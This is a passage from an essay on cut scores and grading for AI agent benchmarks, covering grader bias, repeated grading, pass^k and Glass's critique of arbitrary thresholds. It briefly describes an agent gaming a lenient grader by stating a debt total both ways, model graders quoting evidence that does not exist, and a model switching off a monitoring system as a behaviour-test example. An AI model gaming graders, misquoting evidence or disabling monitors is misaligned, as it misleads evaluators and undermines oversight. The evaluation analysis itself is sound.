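Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which values above 0.41 are "moderate" and values above 0.61 are "substantial". Edgell and colleagues use it to describe their grader's kappa of 0.746 as substantial. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) calls this use of the scale a "category error" because the scale comes from behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority for AI evaluation.

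The objection goes further than where the scale came from. Take a grader that reaches the right verdict on 90 percent of acceptable memos and on 90 percent of unacceptable ones. Its kappa against the truth depends on how many of the memos are acceptable:

| Acceptable memos | Correct verdicts | Kappa | Passing memos that are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 10% |
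| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 68% |

The same grader's agreement, as measured by kappa, counts as "moderate" on an easy benchmark and "substantial" on one of medium difficulty. A minimum kappa also can't distinguish a benchmark where 95 percent of the memos are acceptable from one where 5 percent are, because the grader's kappa is 0.43 on both. Yet a pass from this grader is almost always right on the first benchmark and wrong two times in three on the second.

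In place of the borrowed scale, Caban proposes minimum values of alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model is deployed or complies with a rule. Raising the minimum with the stakes is sensible, but none of these values is based on how many wrong pass decisions a user could accept. Two come from Klaus Krippendorff's advice for content analysis, where 0.67 is the floor for tentative conclusions and 0.80 is the level for reliable ones. The 0.70 is Caban's own proposal. If these minimums are applied to the benchmarks' kappas, MKA's grader meets the one for deployment decisions, and JoyFrontBench's narrowly misses the one for exploratory work. The difference between the two graders mostly reflects how much judgement the criteria require.

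Caban had this difficulty in the same paper, when he and three language models each classified 55 papers on agent evaluation by how they measured agreement. The four raters agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (alpha 0.834), but less on whether the paper had used it properly (0.536). Caban estimates that 80 percent of the papers misused or omitted such statistics, and because of the low agreement he also gives a range, from 60.7 to 84.4 percent. That was better than discarding the estimate because agreement fell below 0.67. His firmest finding is that 26 of the 55 papers report no agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

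High agreement also doesn't show that the graders are right. Caban gives the example of a program that checks an answer about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. An evaluator should therefore report the share of unacceptable deliverables that the grader passes and the share of acceptable ones that it fails, ideally for work near the cut. The cost rule for false passes and false fails can use those two rates directly, but it can't use kappa that way.

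### How human graders err

Some raters are stricter than others. When Edgell and colleagues asked 221 practitioners to rate how realistic the L2-Bench tasks were and how adequate their criteria were, stable differences in severity explained 27 to 33 percent of the variance in the ratings. An evaluator can correct for severity if several officers grade some of the same memos. For example, if one officer scores the shared memos 5 points lower on average than colleagues do, the evaluator can add 5 points to that officer's other scores. This correction isn't possible if every officer reads different memos, because an officer's low scores could then reflect either strict grading or weak memos.

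Strictness shared by all the raters is harder to notice. The L2-Bench practitioners also graded reference answers that experts had approved, and passed them on only 80.9 percent of the criteria. The average reference answer would therefore fail a threshold of 85 percent. Edgell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task, but the raters may have been too strict, or the answers may have had faults.

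A halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences judgements that should be separate. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be independent. Correlations alone can't rule out that the qualities really go together. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in a 1977 experiment by showing students one of two videos of the same teacher, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating.

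Similarly, a credit officer who likes a memo's prose may assume its debt total is right. Officers can reduce this effect by grading all the memos on one criterion before starting the next criterion.

Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Harry Hollingworth reported in 1910 that people who judge a series of sizes overestimate the small ones and underestimate the large ones. Angoff judges similarly overestimate success rates on hard questions and underestimate them on easy ones. If a cautious grader on EverydayBench moves every score halfway towards 3, a perfect deliverable gets all 4s instead of 5s, which is 80 percent and below the 85 percent threshold.

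El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend pass-or-fail judgements over numeric scores because people apply the difference between a 3 and a 4 inconsistently. They say pass-or-fail judgements consistently produce higher agreement, but offer no data. L2-Bench uses pass-or-fail criteria, and its alpha of 0.362 suggests that the format alone does not ensure high agreement when the criteria are hard to apply.

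#### Polarization in panel discussions

Discussion usually brings judges' cut scores closer together, but it can also move the average. Social psychologists have found that after discussing a question, a group often takes a more extreme version of the position most members already favoured, an effect called group polarization. Anne Fitzpatrick applied this research to standard setting in a 1989 review, *Social Influences in Standard Setting*. Two common explanations for the effect are that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and shift in the direction it seems to value, and that they hear more arguments for the majority's side.

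For the loan memo, the five credit officers' cut scores were 70, 74, 76, 78 and 82, with an average of 76 and a standard error of 2.0. Suppose most of them tend to be strict, and after discussion their scores are 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84. The average rises to 82, so a memo must meet nine criteria instead of eight. The standard error falls to 0.7, which makes the new cut score look more precise, even though the officers may only have persuaded each other to be strict.

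Organizers can reduce this pressure by having judges write down their ratings privately before and after the discussion. During the discussion, judges can give reasons before anyone reveals a number, and the chair can ask for the best argument against the majority. Publishing the average from before the discussion next to the final one also helps. Using two panels that never meet is even better, if the budget allows. When both panels' averages shift in the same direction for the same reason, such as many judges having misread a criterion, the shift is easier to defend.

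### How model graders err

#### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour work by the same model or related ones. Caban cites research that found it large enough to distort rankings of agents, and recommends using graders from at least two providers. Recent benchmarks take precautions against self-preference more often than they measure it. Google DeepMind's Singh and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to grade MKA so that the grader would not favour Google's Gemini. They see no sign that Luna favours OpenAI's models instead, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four agents they tested. This is weak evidence, because Astra was 4.1 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the harder criteria and might have been further behind with a neutral grader.

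In L2-Bench, by contrast, the grader is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first, 1.4 points ahead of GPT 5.4. That doesn't prove favouritism either. Edgell and colleagues limit the risk by having the grader check one criterion at a time against an expert's answer, and they acknowledge that systematic errors could account for a lead of this size. A direct test would have people grade a sample of deliverables from each model family, then check whether the model grader wrongly passes more criteria for its own family than for others.

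#### Length and polish

El Filali and Bedar also list biases towards longer answers and towards confident statements, even wrong ones. When Edgell and colleagues adjusted their scores for length, GPT 5.4 fell from second place to fourth. The adjustment can't show whether the grader favours length for its own sake, because a longer answer may meet more criteria. Lawyers in the JudgmentBench study also tended to choose longer answers, so using human graders would not necessarily solve the problem.

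A polished file can mislead a model grader that sees only part of it. A picture of a spreadsheet looks the same whether an agent used formulas or typed in the results, and extracted text leaves out charts and formatting. Singh et al. and Lau et al. therefore use agents as graders, because agents can open the files and run code to inspect the formulas. The grader for the loan memo would also need the company's accounts, or a criterion with the correct debt total, to detect that the leases are missing.

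#### Lenient passing

MKA's grader errs more often by passing a criterion than by failing it. It passed 7.1 percent of the criteria that most of the three experts failed, but failed only 2.1 percent of those that most of them passed. Singh and colleagues found that the grader sometimes gave credit when the correct value appeared in the deliverable but the agent had committed to a different one. An agent could exploit this by giving the debt both with and without the leases. JoyFrontBench's grader is also slightly lenient, scoring applications 0.036 higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic grader for the Remote Labor Index was much more lenient, passing nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human evaluators did.

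Requiring the grader to quote its evidence makes mistakes easier to find but does not prevent them. Caban asked his three language models to quote the sentence behind each classification, and between 8 and 10 percent of the quotations did not appear in the paper. An evaluator can check quotations automatically and send a verdict to a person when the quoted text does not exist.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

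It might seem that a more elaborate grading procedure would reduce these errors. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this at RAND, a research organization, by comparing five ways of having a language model apply a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** the model gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns a score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more structured.
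- **List of items:** the model judges each required item in a separate call, and the program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and an algorithm adjusts the weights.
- **Prompt optimization:** software called DSPy searches for the prompt that gives the smallest grading error on artificial examples.

One study compared models' scores with experts' scores on school essays, answers to biology questions, agents' attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. A single rubric did best overall. Metaprompting and prompt optimization often made the scores worse, and criteria decomposition was consistently less accurate than simpler methods. A list of items had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with many items.

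In the headline result, the single rubric reduced average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. This reduction mainly shows the benefit of a better model, because the baseline graders also used single-rubric prompts but were smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and the open-weight Prometheus. The evidence for a simple method comes from comparing the five methods on the same models.

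Those models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all old now, and none of the tasks required grading a spreadsheet or slide deck. The finding against decomposition is also about subcriteria that a model derived from a general rubric, so it isn't evidence against criteria that bankers wrote themselves. Edgell and colleagues did find something similar with newer models, which gave more stable verdicts with plain instructions than with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included examples. An evaluator should probably start with one clear prompt and add steps only if they bring the grades closer to those people give.

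### From grading errors to pass decisions

Suppose a grader marks each criterion correctly 88.2 percent of the time, the accuracy of BankerToolBench's grader, and that its errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. A loan memo truly meets eight of the ten criteria, and the cut score is 80, so it should pass. The grader can give it eight or more criteria in three ways:

- It marks all eight met criteria correctly: 0.882^8 = 0.366.
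- It misses one of the eight but wrongly credits at least one of the other two: 0.392 × 0.222 = 0.087.
- It misses two of the eight and wrongly credits both of the others: 0.184 × 0.014 = 0.003.

The total is 0.456, so the memo passes only about 46 percent of the time. Memos further from the cut fare better:

| Criteria truly met | Correct result at a cut of 80 | Chance of passing at 88.2% accuracy | Chance of passing at 96% accuracy |
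|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Fail | 4% | 1% |
| 7 | Fail | 15% | 9% |
| 8 | Pass | 46% | 74% |
| 9 | Pass | 74% | 95% |
| 10 | Pass | 90% | 99% |

The last column is there because 88.2 percent may understate the grader's accuracy. That figure measures agreement with bankers, who also make mistakes. If two bankers agree 84.6 percent of the time and their errors are independent and symmetric, each is right about 91.6 percent of the time. If the 88.2 percent measures agreement with individual bankers, a grader whose errors are independent of theirs would be right about 96 percent of the time. But if bankers and the grader tend to overlook the same things, agreement overstates the accuracy of both.

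The direction of the errors also matters. With MKA's error rates, a memo that meets seven criteria passes 17 percent of the time, almost twice as often as with symmetric errors at 96 percent accuracy. Raising the cut to 90 would stop many of these false passes, but it would also fail nearly all the memos that meet exactly eight criteria.

A longer rubric does not make the problem go away. Symmetric errors pull scores towards 50 percent, because a good deliverable has more met criteria to lose than unmet ones to gain. At 88.2 percent accuracy, the expected score is

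expected score = 11.8 + 0.764 × true score

A deliverable that truly meets 80 percent of its criteria scores about 73 on average. With 150 equally weighted criteria, chance moves the score by only about 2.6 points, so the deliverable almost never reaches 80. It would have to meet about 89 percent of the criteria to reach 80 half the time.

Whether this does harm depends on where the cut score came from. Lau and colleagues fitted their cut of 80 percent to scores from their own grader, so it already allows for that grader's typical errors. The Angoff panel's cut for the loan memo, however, refers to what a borderline memo really achieves, so an evaluator who uses it with a model grader should first have both people and the model grade a sample, then convert the cut to the model's scale.

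### What repeated grading can repair

Repeated grading removes random errors. If the grader marks each criterion three times with independent errors, the majority verdict is right with probability

0.882³ + 3 × 0.882² × 0.118 = 0.96

The memo that meets eight criteria then passes about 75 percent of the time instead of 46 percent. Five or seven gradings would help a little more.

Majority voting cannot correct an error that the grader makes every time. Suppose that half of the 11.8 percent error rate comes from criteria that the grader always gets wrong, for instance because it never reads the notes to the accounts. A majority vote of three gradings then reduces the error rate only to about 7 percent, and no number of gradings can bring it below 5.9 percent.

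Whether a grader's errors are mostly consistent or mostly random seems to depend on the question. Caban ran three language models five times each on every paper. On the factual question of which statistic a paper reported, the models repeated their own answers 95 to 100 percent of the time, so nearly all their errors were consistent. Caban contrasts this with earlier research on grading open-ended text, where repetition would help much more because some models' repeated scores were almost arbitrary in the worst case.

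Lau and colleagues report that their grader's accuracy varies by only 0.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) between repeated runs. This doesn't show that its individual verdicts are consistent, because accuracy averaged over thousands of criteria would be just as stable if the grader made different mistakes each time. Consistency is better measured by how often the verdict on the same criterion changes between runs.

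Combining grades from different models can remove biases that the models don't share, but including worse graders can make the result less accurate than a good grader alone. In a study that Caban cites, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A panel of three language models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.432, while a single model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.567. Different models may also share a bias, since they learn from similar data. To check for this, an evaluator needs people to grade a sample of the deliverables, including some on which all the models agree.

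### Grader noise and differences between runs

An agent that writes the loan memo three times may produce two good memos and one bad one. Unlike a grader's random errors, this variation is a real property of the agent, and averaging the runs would hide the risk from the bank. Evaluators measure it with pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k equals *p*^k. In El Filali and Bedar's example, an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70 percent of the time has only a 34.3 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

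They estimate *p* by dividing the number of successes *c* by the number of runs *n*. With few runs, raising that estimate to a power makes the result too high on average. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For seven successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, this gives 35 / 120, or 29 percent, instead of 34.3.

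For a benchmark, the evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. GPT-5.4 passes 16 percent of BankerToolBench's tasks in a single run and 13 percent in all three runs, because it succeeds repeatedly on the same few tasks and rarely on the others. If it had a 16 percent chance on every task, it would pass all three runs on only 0.4 percent of them.

Two agents with nearly the same pass rate can differ a great deal in how consistently they succeed. On JoyFrontBench's test problems, Kimi K3 succeeded in 56.7 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 55.7 percent. But Kimi K3 succeeded in all three runs on only 20 percent of the problems, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in three runs on about 86 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 is therefore the better choice for a user who can check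 each application and try up to three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol is better for someone who has to rely on every attempt.

Some of the variation may come from the grader, though. Across the five models, an average of 48.6 percent of problems had both successes and failures in three runs, but Qiao and colleagues point out that each run included a new evaluation as well as a new application. If an agent built exactly the same application all three times and the grader gave the wrong overall verdict 10 percent of the time, the verdicts would still be mixed on 27 percent of problems (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³).

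Tasks that depend on live information add another source of variation. Huang and colleagues regraded the same EverydayBench deliverables after 30 days, and the average score fell from 68.98 to 61.42 percent as prices and other details on the cited web pages changed. New runs by the agents showed no such decline.

To separate the agent's inconsistency from the grader's, the bank could have the agent write five memos and have the grader grade each one three times within a day or so. Any differences between the three verdicts on one memo come from the grader, while the majority verdicts on the five memos differ mostly because of the agent. Without this check, grader noise can make a reliable agent look unreliable. If an agent's memos are always acceptable but the grader wrongly fails one in ten, the agent's measured pass^3 is only 73 percent.

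## Whether a threshold can be more than arbitrary

Even with perfect graders, the bank would have to choose between cut scores for its loan memos. The Angoff panel's estimates gave 76 points, which in practice means 80, while the credit officers' verdicts on finished memos gave 70. Of the fifty memos in the bank's sample, 20 pass at the higher cut and 30 at the lower one. A company whose agent mostly writes 70-point memos could fairly ask why the bank uses 76, and citing the panel's judgment alone would not be much of an answer.

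### Glass's argument

The best-known argument that a threshold can't be more than arbitrary comes from the educational researcher Gene Glass. His *Standards and Criteria* (1976) set out the argument, which became a much-debated journal article in 1978. Glass starts from the idea that competence is continuous, with most skills ranging from complete absence to conspicuous excellence and no break to mark where incompetence ends.

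That range has no natural cutoff either. If someone named a minimum reading level for succeeding as a parent, critics could easily find successful parents who read below it. Toxicologists once spoke of the "minimal lethal dose" of a poison. J. W. Trevan rejected the idea in 1927, because it implied that a dose could kill most animals of a species while a slightly smaller one killed none.

A percentage is no more natural, because its meaning depends on how hard the questions are. On one American reading test, 56 percent of second-graders could pick out the word "firm" and 88 percent could pick out "girl", although both questions tested the same spelling pattern. Requiring eight out of ten correct answers would be a much harsher standard for questions like "firm" than for questions like "girl".

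Judges have to set the threshold, and Glass argues that their result depends on the method they use. In a 1976 study by Andrew and Hecht, the same eight judges set a pass mark for a 180-question professional examination using two methods. Ebel's method gave 69 percent and Nedelsky's gave 46 percent. Assuming that the average candidate answers half the questions correctly, Glass estimated that 7 percent of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63 percent at the lower. He concludes that every attempt to derive a pass mark is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises".

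In his view, statistical methods only hide the judgement. James Block tried in 1972 to find the level of mastery that did pupils the most good. He taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-graders, most of them in groups that had to reach 65, 75, 85 or 95 percent on a test. He concluded that the 95 percent level was best for later achievement and the 85 percent level for attitudes to the subject. To set a single standard from these results, someone has to decide how much achievement a better attitude is worth.

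Glass also describes the habit of "counting backwards from 100%", in which a designer starts from a perfect score and subtracts an allowance for human error. In 1973 the educator Ralph Tyler allowed 15 percent for lapses, which gave a cutoff of 85 percent. The 80 and 85 percent cutoffs of several agent benchmarks look similar to Tyler's, though EverydayBench's designers explained how demanding theirs was.

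### Continuous quality and yes-or-no decisions

Glass's point about continuity applies better to a memo's overall quality than to some of its parts. For example, the debt total either includes the leases or it doesn't. Making that criterion mandatory requires a judgement about what the committee needs, but it doesn't require picking a point on a scale.

A continuous scale can have a best cut point when the score is used to make a decision. Suppose an analyst at a bank needs three hours to write a memo from scratch. Correcting an agent's memo takes four hours if it scores 60, three if it scores 70 and two if it scores 80. Quality rises smoothly, but using the agent's draft saves time only above 70. The bank can check this by timing how long analysts take to write and correct memos.

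The harm from a bad memo that nobody reviews is much harder to estimate. A rough estimate may be enough, even though, as Glass rightly objects, it depends on who makes it. For the bank's fifty memos, a cut of 80 gives the lowest total harm whenever a false pass is between one and four times as harmful as a false fail, so an officer who says "twice as harmful" and one who says "three times" would choose the same cut.

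That calculation still relies on the officers' verdicts without justifying them. Glass objects to this too, arguing that if judges can justify the line they draw between acceptable and unacceptable work, the evaluator should be able to apply the same reasons directly to the test scores. Kane (2002), writing for bar examiners, gives a reason to rely on the verdicts anyway. Practitioners' experience is in applying standards to real work, so they may recognize an acceptable memo more reliably than they can state a rule for one.

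### Judgement, caprice and due process

Popham and Block both replied to Glass in 1978. They accepted that cut scores are arbitrary in the sense that they rest on judgement, but denied that they have to be capricious. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular cut is well judged. *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (Shepard, 1980) gives two examples of this problem. The committee that licenses American landscape architects switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's in order to pass more candidates. In Georgia, officials set a pass mark for new teachers and lowered it by three standard errors to be safe. When too few teachers passed to fill the vacancies, they discarded that mark and set another. Neither decision was thoughtless, but both show how easily people can use a recognized method to get a result they already want.

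Shepard and Jaeger later held that the standard exists in the judges' minds. Cizek quotes Shepard's description of it as "a psychological construct" and Jaeger's view that a right answer, if there is one, exists only in those minds. On this account, a method is right only if it recovers the standard the judges hold. The results from Andrew and Hecht are a problem for this view, because the same eight judges arrived at 69 percent with one method and 46 percent with another. Either at least one method distorted their standard or they had no definite standard to recover. Even if a method recovered the credit officers' standard perfectly, a loan applicant could still ask why that standard is the right one.

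Cizek answers by appealing to due process, which defends the procedure instead of the number. But two panels can follow the same procedure and reach different cut scores. An agent whose memo scores between them then passes or fails depending on which panel set the threshold. How serious this is depends on how far apart such panels' cut scores are.

### How much the method and the panel matter

In 1989 Jaeger gathered 12 studies, covering 32 tests, in which researchers had used several methods to set a cut score for the same test. For each test he divided the highest cut score by the lowest. The median ratio was about 1.5, according to *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998). At that ratio, a test with a cut of 50 under the most lenient method would have a cut of 75 under the strictest. The ratio for the memo's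 cuts of 76 and 70 is only about 1.1, but a fifth of the sample scores 70, and those memos pass under one cut and fail under the other.

Jaeger's ratio can never be less than 1, so chance differences alone would raise it. Bontempo and colleagues instead compared other methods' cut scores with Angoff cut scores for the same tests, in more than ninety comparisons from ten articles. The average difference was close to zero. When they allowed for variation between studies, only Jaeger's method still differed significantly from Angoff's, so they suggest testing organizations can choose a method for its convenience.

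The choice of method can matter even when the average difference between methods is zero. If one method sets the cut 20 points higher than another on one test and 20 points lower on the next, the differences cancel out, but candidates would care a great deal which method the organizers used. Cut scores varied at least as much within a method as between methods, so much of the disagreement must come from other things, such as the judges, their training and the data they see. Bontempo and colleagues warn that they had few studies and little statistical power.

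The choice of method can greatly change how many candidates fail. Shepard cites a general surgery examination on which Nedelsky's method failed 23 percent of candidates and a version of Ebel's failed 46 percent. Ronald Hambleton, another testing specialist, answered that such gaps are predictable because the methods define mastery differently. Shepard rejects this defence because users can't see the different definitions, and the result is labelled "minimal competence" whichever method is used.

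For the loan memo, an evaluator can state the definition behind each cut. The cut of 76 is based on a borderline memo, while the cut of 70 is based on treating false passes and false fails as equally harmful. If false passes are three times as harmful, the verdicts also lead to a cut of 80. These figures are invented, so the match is not evidence for either method. But an evaluator who gets two different cuts should look for a difference like this in how they were defined before averaging them.

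*Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools* (Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues) compared the pass marks that schools set independently for the same multiple-choice questions. This comparison tests how much a pass mark depends on the panel that sets it.

| | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools compared | 19 | 26 |
| Shared questions | 55 | 60 |
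| Lowest pass mark | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Highest pass mark | about 66.5% | about 73.1% |
| Spread of the middle half of schools | 5.7 points | 6.5 points |

Most schools were fairly close together, and a few outliers account for much of the range. Whether a school used Angoff's or Ebel's method made no significant difference. Schools that were strict in one year tended to be strict in the next (correlation 0.57), so the differences were not just chance. The results don't imply that lenient schools produced unfit doctors, because the shared questions made up only about a third of each examination and students also had to pass other assessments.

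Practical examinations have the same problem. Boursicot, Roberts and Pell (2006), in *Standard Setting for Clinical Competence at Graduation from Medical School*, compared the pass marks that five medical schools set for the same six-station examination using the Angoff method. *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine* describes the disparity between those pass marks as marked.

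Setting the cut by its failure rate still requires choosing whose failure rate counts. In *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools*, Hope, Kluth and colleagues (2021) modelled a pass mark that would fail about 5 percent of students at the highest-scoring schools and up to 40 percent at low-scoring schools. A benchmark designer who wants one deliverable in twenty to fail would likewise have to choose which agents to include.

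### Three kinds of evidence for a cut score

Kane distinguishes three kinds of evidence that a threshold reflects a considered judgement rather than a convenient one. Procedural evidence shows that qualified people followed a sensible process. Internal evidence shows that their judgements are consistent enough for another panel to reach a similar threshold. External evidence compares the threshold with something outside the exercise, such as the result of another method or how well people who passed do later. For an agent benchmark, the corresponding questions are who judged, whether another panel would agree, and whether deliverables that pass do better in use.

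BankerToolBench's 80 percent cut is worth examining because its designers collected more evidence than most. The 21 bankers who rated deliverables knew the work, and their scale referred to a concrete use, sending the result to a boss. Kane reports acceptable results from similar studies with 10 to 20 participants, so the panel was large enough by that measure.

The steps after the ratings are weaker. The designers settled for "needs light edits" because no deliverable had done better, so the agents' results helped determine what a pass means. The designers also chose the statistic that produced the 80, and they describe no separate body that reviewed these choices. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, recommends asking who wrote a threshold, who profits from it and who may revise it. The paper is about definitions of artificial general intelligence,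 but the questions are just as useful when a company sets a pass threshold for agents it sells.

Nobody knows whether another panel would have arrived at 80, because the published agreement figures cover deliverables and criteria, not the cut. Kane suggests dividing participants into three or four groups that work independently. BankerToolBench's designers could do something similar with their existing data by splitting the bankers randomly into two halves and finding the best cut for each. If the cuts were 70 and 90, there would be little reason to prefer 80 to any other number in between. This test would be rough because few of the rated deliverables scored above 80.

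The designers did not track passing deliverables through to use with a client, and most of GPT-5.4's passes contained critical errors, which is a bad sign. Bankers preferred higher-scoring deliverables, but this supports the score and not the cut, since they would have the same preference if the cut were 60 or 95. A better test would give bankers a mix of passing and failing drafts without the scores and record how long they take to make each one ready for a client. METR's study of software maintainers provided this kind of external evidence on SWE-bench's threshold, and the threshold performed badly.

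Where such evidence is hard to get, a second standard-setting method can supply some. *Using the Results of Multiple Standard Setting Methods to Inform Policy* (2017) recommends this approach, but says that the methods are likely to disagree and that practitioners have had little guidance on what to tell policymakers when they do.

Even good external evidence rarely singles out one number. As Shepard points out, people just above and just below a cut are virtually indistinguishable, while those far from it on either side do differ. If bankers can finish drafts that score above 80 faster than drafts that score below it, the same will probably be true of a cut at 75 or 85. The evidence can rule out a cut of 40, but somebody still has to choose a number from the range that remains. Glass's argument is convincing within that range, but much less convincing across the whole scale.

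### Exam pass marks applied to models

Evidence that a cut score works for people doesn't necessarily apply to machines. In March 2023, ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that GPT-4 had scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's percentile depended heavily on the comparison group. The estimate of the 90th percentile was based on approximate figures for a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

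| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume normally distributed scores. One of Martínez's tables gives the 45th percentile instead of the 48th for those who passed.

GPT-4's bar exam pass is better supported than its percentile. OpenAI's reported score of 298 combines 158 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the essays. Martínez reproduced the 158 but questioned how the essays were graded. GPT-4 would still reach Arizona's passing score of 273 with any essay score of at least 115.

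A pass may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Kane explains that a bar exam should assure the public that new lawyers are ready for entry-level practice. The exam tests only some of the skills they need, and relies on people who have those skills tending to have the rest. Martínez doubts that it is a good proxy for legal competence even in people, because multiple-choice questions don't resemble lawyers' work. He adds that a model trained on a huge body of text is in effect taking a closed-book exam as an open-book one.

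An analyst who can explain lease accounting in an exam will usually look for leases when reading a company's accounts. An agent might answer every exam question about leases correctly and still leave them out of its memo on the company. The same exam score would then be weaker evidence about the agent than about the analyst.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that 60 percent of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used benchmarks built from medical exams. *KokushiMD-10* (2025) applied the official pass marks to 33 models on 50 Japanese licensing exams from ten health professions, and twelve models passed at least one exam. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) warns against taking high scores as evidence that models outperform doctors.

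Alaa and colleagues argue that examiners refined these exams over decades by observing people, and that there is "no compelling reason" to assume the exams serve the same purpose for models. They propose matching exam cases with the records of similar real patients to see whether a model's accuracy on the exam predicts its accuracy on the patients. When they tested popular benchmarks against real clinical data, they found significant gaps. A pass mark for models is useful only if exam scores predict their real performance, and it needs to differ from the human pass mark if the scores predict performance differently for models than for people.

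A performance standard for a deliverable carries over from human analysts to AI agents more easily than one for an exam. The committee uses the memo itself, whoever wrote it, so the bank can require the same of an agent's memo as of an analyst's. The cut score may still have to differ, because an agent's memo can have different flaws from an analyst's memo with the same score.

### Reporting scores without a threshold

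Glass would rather do without cut scores and judge only whether performance goes up or down. People who disagree about whether a reading score is good can usually agree that a higher one is better.

Shepard thinks the answer depends on how the threshold is used. She opposes cut scores for judging a school programme, because the percentage who pass reflects only changes near the cut. Comparing agents on a benchmark is a similar task. Suppose an agent's five memos score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90, and after an update they score 60, 70, 70, 70 and 90. With a cut of 80, the pass rate is 20 percent both times, although the average rises from 54 to 72. If another agent's five memos all go from 70 to 80, its pass rate jumps from 0 to 100 percent, although its average rises by only 10 points.

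A benchmark's designer can avoid this by publishing the whole distribution of scores. The distribution is more useful if people have also judged some of the work, because users can then see how much of the work at or above each score is acceptable. In the bank's sample, 65 percent of the memos with at least 60 points were acceptable, as were all of those with at least 90. A bank whose analysts rewrite every draft could require 60 points, while one that wants to send memos unread could require 90. Neither has to use a threshold that the designer chose for some other purpose. Publishing the distribution does not remove every cut score, however, because someone still has to decide what counts as meeting each criterion.

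Judging by change also leaves whoever deploys the agent to decide whether each memo goes to the committee, and knowing that the agent has improved since last year doesn't settle that. Glass admits that this approach raises the question of how much change is enough. Popham, Hambleton and the philosopher Michael Scriven all argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepts this only if people would make pass-or-fail decisions anyway and the benefits of the standard outweigh the harm from wrong classifications. The bank clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the alternative, and if an analyst can check every memo cheaply, the bank may not need a cut score.

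For decisions that need a threshold, Shepard recommends combining judgements about the test's content with data on how many would pass, and using contrasting groups to check the result. The deployer can also introduce the threshold gradually. Glass describes a Florida school district that in 1975 changed its definition of "mentally retarded", the term then in use, from an IQ below 75 to a combination of several cutoffs. So few pupils met all of them that the special classes emptied and their pupils moved into regular classes, where teachers had neither the training nor the materials to help them. After a chaotic first month, the administration brought back the old definition. Glass would have moved the cutoff slightly and watched what happened.

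The bank could start by sending memos without a full review only if they score at least 90, and have an analyst check a random sample of them. If nearly all are sound, it could lower the threshold to 80. The analyst should also read some of the memos that fail, because otherwise the bank wouldn't know how much good work it is rejecting.

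## Thresholds in safety evaluations

The bank can lower its threshold step by step because a bad memo costs it at most one loan. Nobody can experiment like that with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so AI companies test for such dangers before they release a model.

Safety evaluations measure either capability or behaviour. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network, so a high score is a warning. A behaviour test measures how often a model does something unacceptable, such as helping with an obvious crime or switching off a monitoring system. For the bank's agent, a capability test would check whether it can find a customer's email address, and a behaviour test would check whether it emails the customer against the bank's rules.

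### Ruling a capability out or in

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can use two cut scores. They judge the capability absent if the model scores below the rule-out threshold and present if it scores above the rule-in threshold. A score between the two is inconclusive, so the developer has to investigate further or take precautions as if the model had the capability.

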